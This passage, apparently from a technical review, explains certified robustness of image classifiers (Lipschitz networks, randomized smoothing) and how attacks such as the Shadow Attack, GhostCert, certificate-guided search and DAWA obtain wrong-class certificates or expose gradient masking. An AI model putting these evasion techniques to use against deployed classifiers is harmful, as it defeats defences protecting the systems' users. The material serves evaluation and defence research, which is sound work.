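It is hard to find a small L that is still correct. The usual method multiplies the constants of the layers. In the network above, the first layer can stretch a change by a factor of 2, ReLU by 1 and the output layer by √2, so the product is about 2.83. The true constant is √2, about 1.41. From the input (0.5, 0.5), where y = 0, the answer changes at y = 0.3. The certified radius is therefore 0.3/2.83 ≈ 0.11, half the true radius of 0.21. The error can grow with depth. For example, overestimating the constant of each of ten layers by 10% makes the product 2.6 times too large.

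Developers avoid much of this loss by choosing layers with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each matrix has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any product of them. A network built this way has a known L of 1, and training only has to produce large margins. A large margin means little unless L is known and small, as Brau and colleagues show by comparing such a network with an ordinary one, ResNet-56, on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to 0 within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The orthogonal network's answer was provably safe up to a distance of about 0.24.

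Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take a lot of computation, and for years most certifiable networks had no more than 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update each matrix in a way that keeps it orthogonal, using at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. They also replace convolutions, the usual way for an image network to combine neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the data, which cannot stretch it. These changes let them train networks with one and two billion parameters.

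The method does not yet work well for transformers, an important kind of network. Attention, their central operation, has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the input also determines the weights that the layer applies to it. Researchers have designed substitutes that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomized smoothing

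Randomized smoothing changes how the system uses the network, but not the network itself. The system makes many copies of the input and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy. It classifies each copy with the network, called the base classifier f, and answers with the most common class. Let A be the class that f is most likely to choose on a noisy copy, with probability pA, and let B be the runner-up, with probability pB.

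The certified radius depends on how quickly an attacker can reduce pA. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of Φ.

1. If the attacker moves the image by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r.
2. The classifier f assigns some region of inputs to class A, and the cloud had probability pA of landing there. In the worst case, that region contains exactly the points that become relatively least likely after the move. How much likelier a point becomes depends only on how far it lies in the direction of the move. The worst region is therefore everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to that direction.
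3. If this boundary lies a distance t ahead of the original image, a noisy copy stays behind it with probability Φ(t/σ). Setting this equal to pA gives t = σΦ⁻¹(pA).
4. After the move, the boundary is only t − r ahead. The new probability of class A is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), whatever f is.
5. By the same argument, the new probability of class B is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ).
6. Class A still wins if Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ is larger than Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ.

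Solving step 6 for r shows that the answer is safe against every change smaller than

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this radius for the ℓ2 norm. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so r = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Brau and colleagues point out that the result is another Lipschitz certificate. Φ⁻¹(pA) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ (step 4), and the noise alone guarantees this, even if the base classifier has no Lipschitz constant of its own.

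The system cannot know pA exactly, so it computes a lower bound from the vote count. Since pB can be at most 1 − pA, it uses the simpler radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) with that lower bound. Suppose all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label and the permitted error rate is 0.001. The chance of a unanimous vote is pA^100,000, which is 0.001 when pA = 0.99993, so the lower bound is 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. The system cannot certify a larger radius with this many votes, even if the base classifier never errs on noisy copies. Ten times as many votes would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ. In their CIFAR-10 tests, Jung and Szyller used 10,000 votes with σ = 0.25, which limits the radius to 3.2σ, or 0.8.

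The error rate, usually written α, describes the sampling. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) states that, with probability at least 1 − α, the computed lower bound is no higher than the true pA. If α is 0.001 and the same image is certified repeatedly with fresh noise, at most one run in 1,000, on average, will produce a bound that is too high, and only such a run can produce a false certificate. If the bound is correct, the whole ball is safe, so an α of 0.001 does not mean that 0.1% of the ball is unsafe.

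The rate applies to all attempts, including those that end without a certificate, so 10,000 attempts could produce up to ten false certificates on average, however many attempts succeed. The rate also assumes a single run per image. Someone who ran the procedure 1,000 times on one image and kept the largest radius could have up to a 63% chance of reporting a false certificate. The certificate describes an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. A system in use votes over a finite number of copies each time it answers, so it has a separate small chance of naming the wrong winner.

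Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1% error rate unsuitable for security-critical uses, and object that a lower rate would need many more noisy copies. But with 100,000 unanimous votes, cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and doubling the number of votes would restore it. Their objection to the amount of computation needed even at the higher error rate is harder to answer. Certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, so most studies certify no more than 1,000 test images.

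A larger σ allows a larger certified radius but makes the image harder to classify. Sun and colleagues found that the best σ varies widely from image to image, and proved that a system may choose it separately for each image as long as the choice is constant throughout the certified ball. They use a second smoothed model to make the choice and certify that it is constant. The error rates of the two certifications add up, and answering takes about 60% more computation. At a radius of 1, certified accuracy was 15.7% higher than with earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and 17.1% higher on ImageNet.

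Ordinary classifiers also do badly on noisy images. Developers can train the classifier on noise or place a denoiser in front of it. The proof works for any f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier, so the certificate still holds. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are very good denoisers. But *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) showed that errors in these models' noise estimates leave the classifier with images unlike those it was trained on. Training the classifier on the most damaging errors raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

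### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table lists Kaulen's six networks from the competition report, then the best models of Hu and colleagues. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. "Undecided" is the share of images on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time. Lipschitz certification has no time limit, so this column does not apply to it.

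| Dataset and limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
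| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 81.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255 | LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | 92.7% | 55.8% | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% | – |

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ rows are not comparable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than twelve times 36/255. The 81.7% therefore covers only very small perturbations. The two ImageNet rows describe different models, because Hu and colleagues trained one for each radius.

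These may not be the highest certified accuracies known. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the undisputed leaders on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, and Kaulen's networks for that setting use a different method. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues compare their models only with other Lipschitz networks. The method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) beats most earlier methods on ImageNet. It trails those that use diffusion models but runs 9 to 12 times faster than they do.

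Certified accuracy remains well below attack-tested accuracy. At ℓ∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the two best models in Scionis and colleagues' comparison had 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost twice the 35.49% certified accuracy in the table. Brau and colleagues report 74% for the most robust adversarially trained model, but they don't state the norm or the perturbation limit.

Loose proofs explain very little of this difference. When a complete verifier finishes checking an image, it has either proved the image robust or found a counterexample. For CNN-7 at 8/255, the verifier left only 1.34% of the images undecided, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%. The network is therefore less robust than the adversarially trained models appear to be. Those models are also larger and had more training data, so training for certification may not explain the whole gap.

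The undecided images matter more at 2/255, where the wide network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61% and the narrower network's from 66.04% to 72.62%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, although its certified accuracy is almost six points lower.

An adversarially trained model is still a better choice than Kaulen's networks for a developer who wants as many images as possible to withstand attack at 8/255. That would change only if future attacks lowered the 67.8% by about 31 points, which is unlikely given the record of adversarial training. The case for certification is stronger when a system must identify which individual answers an attacker could not have changed, because attack tests can't show this for a new input.

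Both choices reduce accuracy on clean images. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images right, compared with 57% for the networks certified at 8/255. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter model classifies 57.0% of images correctly and can certify 41.2% at the smaller radius. If its answer were withheld whenever the check failed, correct answers would be lost on 15.8% of all images, even with no attacker present.

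Mangal and colleagues argue that this drawback is not inherent. If images of different classes always lie at least 2ε apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. Their co-author Klas Leino has also proved that one such classifier has a Lipschitz certificate that gives the exact robustness radius at every point. The proof does not show that training can find this classifier, which may also need a much larger network than an equally robust classifier without the certificate.

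Results from larger networks give this argument some support. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making a 32-layer network four times as wide. Extra depth stopped helping, as certified accuracy was 26.9% at 64 layers and 26.8% at 128. More data also helps, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Adversarial training faces a similar problem. The 74% model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and the trend its developers fitted implies that reaching the expected plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations.

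## The case that certificates do not yet give security

Cullen and colleagues argue in a position paper for ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, that even with a true certificate, the user does not know whether the answer is right or whether anyone has tampered with the input. A more accurate network or a faster verifier would not resolve this objection.

### What the radius leaves out

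Their example is a classifier that ignores its input. Suppose there are two classes, "cat" and "dog", and the base classifier answers "cat" with probability 0.75 for any image at all, as if it were tossing a weighted coin. A developer applies randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5. At every point pA is 0.75 and pB is 0.25, so the smoothing formula gives

r = (0.5/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.75) − Φ⁻¹(0.25)) = 0.25 × (0.674 + 0.674) ≈ 0.34

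Every image therefore has a certified radius of 0.34, or slightly less with a finite number of votes. The certificates are true, because the majority vote is "cat" for every image and no change of any size could alter it. But the model's accuracy is just the share of images that show cats, so it could be 50% on one set of images and 0% on another, with the same radius of 0.34 on both. A classifier that always answered "cat" would be no more useful and would get a radius of 1.9 with 100,000 votes.

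Academic results mostly avoid this problem because researchers know the true label of every test image. On a balanced test set, the classifier that always answers "cat" would have a verified robust accuracy of only 50%. A system in use doesn't have true labels, which is why it needs a classifier.

In the earlier example with 1,000 images, the model classified 900 correctly and the verifier certified 300 of those. Suppose the verifier can also certify 60 of the 100 wrong answers. The published figure would still be 30%, because it counts only correct answers. In use, the system would issue 360 certificates, one in six of them for a wrong answer. Its users could not tell which certificates those were.

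Some published scores can mislead even when the labels are true. Many papers on randomized smoothing report the average certified radius, the mean over all test images, counting each wrong answer as 0. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any average if the tester takes enough votes. They compare it with a classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every image correctly, so its majority vote is always right. With two equally common classes, σ = 1 and 200 votes per image, the constant classifier scores 0.913 and the accurate one 0.909. With 100,000 votes, the constant classifier would reach 1.9, while the accurate one cannot exceed 1.28 however many votes are taken.

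Sun and colleagues also surveyed papers from leading conferences. Ten papers customised a model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those based the claim on the average radius alone. Certified accuracy at a stated radius is the safer score, because the constant classifier can't get more than half the images right.

### Certificates for altered images

A verifier computes the radius from the model and the input it receives. If someone has altered that input, the verifier measures the distance from the altered version to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Theorem 1 in the position paper states formally that, without the true label, a certificate cannot show whether an input is clean or adversarial.

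An attacker can therefore get a certificate for a wrong answer by moving the input well past the boundary between the classes. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, the input was at distance 4 from the boundary. If an attacker moves that input by 5, straight across the boundary, it ends up at distance 1 on the other side, with a valid certified radius of 1 for the wrong class.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that this also works on image classifiers, with changes that still look natural. Its "Shadow Attack" is a version of PGD without a fixed limit on the size of the change. Instead, it penalises changes that differ abruptly between neighbouring pixels, shift the overall colour a lot, or alter the red, green and blue values unequally. The resulting change is mostly a smooth lightening and darkening of the picture. Randomized smoothing gives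 a large radius only when one class wins the vote by a wide margin, so the attack searches for a single change that sends a whole batch of noisy copies to the same wrong class.

The table gives the mean certified radius in ℓ2 for unaltered images and for altered images that the model got wrong.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Altered images, wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
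| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger radii than the unaltered ones at every noise level, so a user who trusted answers with large radii would have trusted the wrong answers more. On ImageNet, the altered images' radii were not larger at the two higher noise levels, although the paper's text describes them as larger on average. The attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes for each ImageNet image, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

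Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that uses interval bounds. At ℓ∞ 8/255, the eight larger networks gave a certified correct answer for 28.8% of unaltered images on average, and a certified wrong answer for 32.7% of altered ones. At 2/255, the figures were 46.1% and 50.2%. All of these certificates are valid, because every altered image lies outside the ball that the verifier certified, or could have certified, around the original.

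The Shadow Attack needs large changes. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) describes GhostCert, an attack that makes much smaller changes on ImageNet by altering only the parts of a picture that matter most to the classifier, along the natural outlines of objects. In one of the paper's examples, the original picture had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack changed it by 13.28 in ℓ2 and got a radius of 1.14 for a wrong class, while GhostCert changed it by 4 and got 1.23. With the paper's 1,000 votes per image, 1.23 is the highest radius possible at σ = 0.5, which would mean that every noisy copy got the same wrong label. A change of 4 spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values of such a picture would shift each value by about 1% of its range.

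When the attacker accepts any wrong class, Vo and colleagues count an attack as successful if the system no longer certifies the image as its original class, even if the system refuses to answer. Their results are clearer when the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, because success then requires a certificate for that class. GhostCert succeeded on more than 80% of images against a smoothed ensemble of three networks with a noise level of σ = 0.25, while the Shadow Attack succeeded on just over 20%. More noise made success much harder. In a smaller test with 20 images at σ = 0.5, GhostCert never succeeded with a change of 2 and succeeded on 30% of images with a change of 10.

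Participants in a user study by Vo and colleagues saw two attacked images and picked the one that looked more natural. They chose GhostCert's 58% to 74% of the time, depending on the size of the change. The study didn't test whether people could tell an attacked image from an original, so it doesn't establish Vo and colleagues' claim that the changes are imperceptible.

### What an attacker learns from a certificate

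A published certificate can also help an attacker search. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, designed an attack that uses the certified radius at each point it visits. It has two stages:

1. While the model still gives the original answer, the certificate shows that no adversarial example lies within the certified radius. The attacker can skip that whole region and jump just beyond it, in the direction that most reduces the model's lead for the original class.
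2. Once the answer changes, the certificate at the new point shows that every input within its radius has the same wrong answer. The attacker can move back towards the original image by almost that distance without losing the adversarial example.

Suppose the boundary is at distance 1 and the certified radius is always 80% of the true distance to it. Each time, the attacker jumps 5% further than the current radius, with a minimum jump of 0.05. The first radius is 0.8, so the first jump is 0.84. The second jump is 0.134, and the third is the minimum of 0.05, which takes the attacker across the boundary to 1.024. The attacker then steps back 0.018, which reduces the total change to 1.006. With fixed steps of 0.05, the attacker would have needed 21 steps to cross the boundary.

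Cullen and colleagues tested the attack on smoothed classifiers, using the ℓ2 norm. The table compares it with PGD. The median change covers only the images on which each attack succeeded.

| Dataset | σ | Success, guided by certificates | Success, PGD | Median change, guided | Median change, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 2.23 | 2.62 |
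| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the certificates made the changes 7% to 15% smaller at nearly the same success rate. They also made the attack faster. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, its median time was 0.53 seconds, compared with 2.17 seconds for PGD. The benefit looks much larger in the ImageNet medians, but the guided attack failed on many images where PGD succeeded. If those images needed larger changes, leaving them out would lower the guided attack's median.

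Every successful change was larger than the certified radius, so the attack did not refute any certificate. It can also help defenders, because the size of a successful change is an upper limit on the true radius. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the median successful change was 56% larger than the certified radius, compared with 72% for PGD.

One remedy, which the position paper argues for, is to show certificates only to trusted users. But hiding only the radius achieves little, because in randomized smoothing anyone who knows σ and the share of votes for each class can calculate it. Cullen and colleagues found that the attack could still produce smaller changes when the attacker's guess of σ was 50% too high. They recommend releasing only the predicted class, but they did not test how well this works, and they expect that a determined attacker could train a substitute model and attack that.

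Keeping certificates secret has two further weaknesses. If a system refuses to answer whenever the check fails, an attacker can infer from each refusal that the radius was below the required limit. An attacker with white-box access can also compute the certificates directly, so a defence that depends on hiding them falls short of the usual standard. Publishing certificates makes attacks somewhat easier, but attacks are possible without them. PGD achieved similar results on the two smaller datasets without using certificates.

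### Whether the word "guarantee" misleads people

Cullen and colleagues also worry that a user told that an answer is "guaranteed robust" may assume it is correct and drop other precautions. In their position paper, they warn of security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them safer.

There is little evidence for this. The paper argues by analogy with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much published results can reveal about any one person. It offers no study of people who use robustness certificates. Such a study would be hard to do in the field, because few organisations use certified models. Mangal and colleagues, who favour certification, acknowledged in 2023 that it was not widely adopted. A laboratory study would be easier. Researchers could show one group a model's answers with certificates and another group the answers without them,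 then count the errors each group catches.

Defenders of certificates can reply that researchers never promised correct answers. Jung and Szyller, for example, define a certified claim as a claim that the prediction for a specific input does not change. Researchers also state other limits openly. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* warns that high certified accuracy does not generally ensure robustness to other kinds of change, or to the same changes when the inputs differ strongly from the test data.

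This reply is right about the definition, but it doesn't show that users will read certificates that way. The warning about other kinds of change is in an appendix. Mangal and colleagues' theorem for systems in use concludes that a certified input "is not an adversarial example", but the condition that the attacker stays within ε appears in the proof and the surrounding text. A specialist will supply that condition, but someone who reads only the theorem may not.

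Researchers also propose using certificates to approve inputs, which makes misreading a certificate more likely to matter. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces a certificate with a check that needs less computation and approves or rejects inputs that someone may have altered. On average, the check approves an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped in at most a share α of cases. It needs no true labels, so this limit covers changes in the model's prediction, not whether the prediction is correct. If the model misclassifies the original image, the check can approve the same mistake on the altered one, and this does not count as a failure. The limit is also an average over all inputs, so failures could be concentrated in one class.

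The worry about complacency is therefore plausible but untested. A developer can easily reduce the risk by describing the certificate accurately, for example as "no change smaller than 0.34 would alter this answer, but the answer may be wrong".

### What partial protection is worth

The strongest defence of certificates is that they stop some attacks. Mangal and colleagues' theorem rules out adversarial examples among certified inputs, but according to Theorem 1 of the position paper, a certificate cannot identify adversarial examples. Both theorems can hold because they make different assumptions about the attacker. Mangal and colleagues' theorem, which is the guarantee described earlier for inputs that the system checks as they arrive, holds only if the attacker stays within ε.

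The attacks on certified models are consistent with the theorem. Two certified balls with different answers cannot overlap, so an altered image with a certificate for another class must differ from the original by at least the sum of the two radii. In the example from Vo and colleagues, the radii were 0.40 and 1.23, so any such attack needed a change of at least 1.63, and GhostCert used a change of 4.

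The theorem also limits how many certified answers can be wrong. The model in the earlier example misclassifies 100 of 1,000 unaltered images. If an attacker changes each image by no more than ε, at most 100 wrong answers can be certified, because a certified answer always matches the model's answer for the original image. An attacker who can exceed ε might get certified wrong answers for all 1,000.

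Developers could reject GhostCert's image by requiring a certified radius of at least 4, but they would then reject every other image too, because with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes no certified radius can exceed 1.9. A larger σ would raise that limit but lower accuracy. How much protection a feasible radius gives depends on whether real attackers have reason to stay within it, which a later section examines.

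Even an attacker who stays within ε can do harm by making the check fail. If a correctly classified image is less than 2ε from a change of class, the attacker can move it close enough to the boundary that the system refuses to answer. In the worst case, most of the certified answers that remain could be wrong, although there would be no more than 100 of them. Vo and colleagues attacked a single smoothed network with σ = 0.5, aiming for a chosen wrong class. Changes of size 2 were usually too small to get a certificate for that class, but they made the system refuse to answer on 84% of the images.

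## How attack-based tests report robustness that is not there

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the same attack would probably have succeeded against a weaker model. Many published tests did not meet this condition. The attack failed because it had no gradient to follow, optimised the wrong objective, stopped too early or contained a bug, and the testers recorded the failure as robustness. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

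How far readers can trust a test depends partly on how easily they can spot such mistakes. Some stand out, but others leave the test looking normal.

### Vanishing gradients

Defensive distillation was one of the first defences to fail in this way. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed it in 2015 and reported that it cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. The developer trains one network, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training, both networks divide their logits by a "temperature", say 100, before converting them into probabilities. The second network therefore learns logits about 100 times larger than usual. The developer sets the temperature back to 1 before deploying the network, but the logits stay large.

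Take a network with two classes, whose logits differ by 2 after the division by 100. PGD, the standard gradient attack, fares as follows:

1. With the division in place, the wrong class has a probability of e⁻²/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.12. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit also has size 0.12, so the attack has a direction to follow.
2. Without the division, the margin is 200 and the wrong class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores 0.
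3. The correct class now has a probability of exactly 1, and both the loss and its gradient are exactly 0. As with the oversized logits described earlier, PGD has no direction to move in, and the image stays where it started, however many steps the tester allows.
4. If the attacker divides the logits by 100 before computing the loss, the gradient returns to 0.12 and the attack works again. The division doesn't change which logit is largest, so any image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original.

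Defensive distillation kept one kind of search from finding adversarial examples but did not remove them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner computed the attacker's loss directly from the logits, and their attacks succeeded on distilled networks 100% of the time.

A tester who looks at the gradients will notice that they are all 0. A smaller margin causes an error that is harder to notice. With a margin of 20, the wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic can store. But the correct class has a probability of 1 minus that number, which rounds to 1. The gradient then includes the wrong class's contribution but not the correct class's, so its direction is distorted. PGD ignores the gradient's size and takes full steps in that direction, so the image changes and the test looks normal.

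Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, describe a remedy from earlier work that doesn't require the attacker to know the temperature. The attacker divides all logits by the gap between the two highest, treating that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. After the division, the top two logits always differ by 1. An attack with this rescaled loss gets results in 100 steps comparable to those that AutoAttack, the standard package of four attacks, gets in 4,900.

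### Steps without a slope, and too few of them

When a model contains a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding, the attacker replaces it with a smooth stand-in. The measured robustness then depends on how well the attacker chose the stand-in.

Spiking neural networks have this problem in every layer. Each neuron adds up its inputs and sends a 1 (a "spike") if the total exceeds a threshold and a 0 otherwise. Developers need a stand-in for this jump from 0 to 1 to train the network, and testers commonly reused the same one for attacks. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven stand-ins and found that the choice greatly affected how often the attack succeeded. The least effective one varied between experiments.

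Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, explain why no single stand-in works everywhere. A common one replaces the slope of the jump with

g(x) = α / (2[1 + (παx/2)²])

where x is the neuron's distance from its threshold and α sets how sharp the curve is. A sharp curve resembles the real jump more closely, but it falls towards 0 sooner. For a neuron at distance 1, raising α from 2 to 20 cuts the slope from 0.092 to 0.010, and over many layers such small factors multiply until the gradient vanishes. A flat curve keeps the gradient alive but describes the network less accurately.

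Wang and colleagues' attack sets α separately for every neuron, time step and image. It keeps a running average of the neuron's distance from its threshold and sets α in inverse proportion to that average, so a neuron that is usually far from the threshold gets a flatter curve. They also made the search's step size adapt to how much the gradient has been oscillating.

Their most extreme result came from a network of parallel spiking neurons trained on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training. Every attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The success rate was 45% with one published gradient method, 70% with a second and 78% with the stand-in used in training. The adaptive stand-in raised it to 97%, and adding the new search raised it to almost 99%. A tester who used only the first method could have reported that the network was fairly robust, even though fewer than 1.5% of images withstood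 the best attack.

The effect was usually smaller. On a more conventional spiking network, the attack's success rate rose from 75% with the training stand-in to 88% with both changes. When the network first turned each image into random spikes, an older method did slightly better than the new one, succeeding 63.6% of the time compared with 62.8%.

Earlier studies of spiking networks also stopped their attacks too early, comparing gradient methods using PGD with only 10 steps. Two published methods had looked better than the training stand-in with 10 steps, but Wang and colleagues found them worse on CIFAR-10 with 100. They suggest that the two methods only raise the loss faster at the start. Success rates were still rising slowly even after 1,000 steps.

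These networks had all undergone adversarial training, but the training attack took only five steps and used a poor gradient. Adversarial training has a good record on ordinary image networks, whose gradients are usable, but a developer can't assume it will work as well on a new architecture.

### Randomness

If a defence makes random choices at each use, the gradient from a single run is unreliable, and the attacker has to average over many runs, as described earlier. Randomness can also mislead the tester when counting successful attacks. Suppose an altered image fools the model on 30% of runs. A tester who runs the model on it once will probably record the attack as a failure, but an attacker who can submit the same image ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether the tester should report the success rate for one attempt or for several depends on whether the real system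 lets people retry.

### Attacks that pursue the wrong goal

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers could easily bypass ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. An attack that aims only to fool the classifier often produces images that the detector catches, so the defence looks strong until someone designs an attack to fool both at once.

A newer defence has the same weakness in a form that AutoAttack misses. It adds a "dummy" class for every real one, so a classifier for ten kinds of object has twenty outputs. The developer trains the network to label normal pictures of pandas "panda" and adversarially altered ones "dummy panda". In use, the system reports both as "panda".

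Suppose an image of a panda produces the logits in the first column, and an attack changes them to those in the second.

| Output | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Panda | 5 | 1 |
| Dummy panda | 3 | 6 |
| Gibbon | 2 | 3 |
| Dummy gibbon | 1 | 1 |

The goal of a standard attack is to push the correct class's logit below the highest of the others. Here the attack has done so by a margin of 5, but the system still answers "panda". To change the answer, an attacker has to get a gibbon output above both panda outputs, and the higher panda output is still 3 above the highest gibbon output. The training also makes "dummy panda" the easiest class to reach, so the standard goal steers the search towards a result that leaves the answer unchanged.

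Yu and colleagues built an attack, DAWA, that works against both outputs at once. It gives the real class a weight of

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z − z′)))

and the dummy class a weight of 1 − w, where z and z′ are their logits and c controls how abruptly the weight shifts. With c = 2, close to the best value they found in one setting, the attack on the panda starts with 98% of the weight on "panda". If it reached the second column, almost all the weight would be on "dummy panda".

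The tests covered three variants of adversarial training, each combined with dummy classes, at an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. The CIFAR-100 dataset is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Training method | Accuracy, unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Under DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
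| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 70.71% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 56.73% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency | 72.29% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

AutoAttack overstated robust accuracy by 10 to 29 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 it also ranked the three models incorrectly, placing the MART model last when it was the most robust under DAWA. Extra computation does not explain the gap, because DAWA beat AutoAttack's final result on the first model within three steps. The rounding problem does not explain it either. The attack that divides the logits by the top gap still left that model with 65% accuracy because it used the standard objective.

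The dummy classes may even have made the network less robust. Jung and Szyller trained the same type of network, ResNet-18, with ordinary adversarial training. Their network had 84% accuracy on unaltered images and 49% under PGD, while the first model in the table had 89% and about 30%. The comparison is rough because different teams trained the two networks and a stronger attack would lower the 49% somewhat. But it suggests that the developers gained a few points of ordinary accuracy and lost far more robustness, although the standard test showed an improvement in both.

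### How often new defences failed

A list of broken defences doesn't show how common the problem is, because researchers may pick the ones that look easiest to break. Two reviews avoided this by fixing their selection in advance.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed white-box security without a certificate. Seven relied on gradient masking, through randomness, vanishing gradients or operations that have no gradient. Under attacks adapted to them, six of the seven were at most 9% accurate, and the seventh was 55% accurate. One of the two defences that did not rely on masking was the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen further defences.

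The second review, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022), covered networks that classify items by their links, such as scientific papers by their citations. Attackers try to fool these networks by adding or removing links. Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven, usually the most cited in each. Nearly all of the 49 had been tested only against attacks designed for another model, typically a standard undefended network called a GCN.

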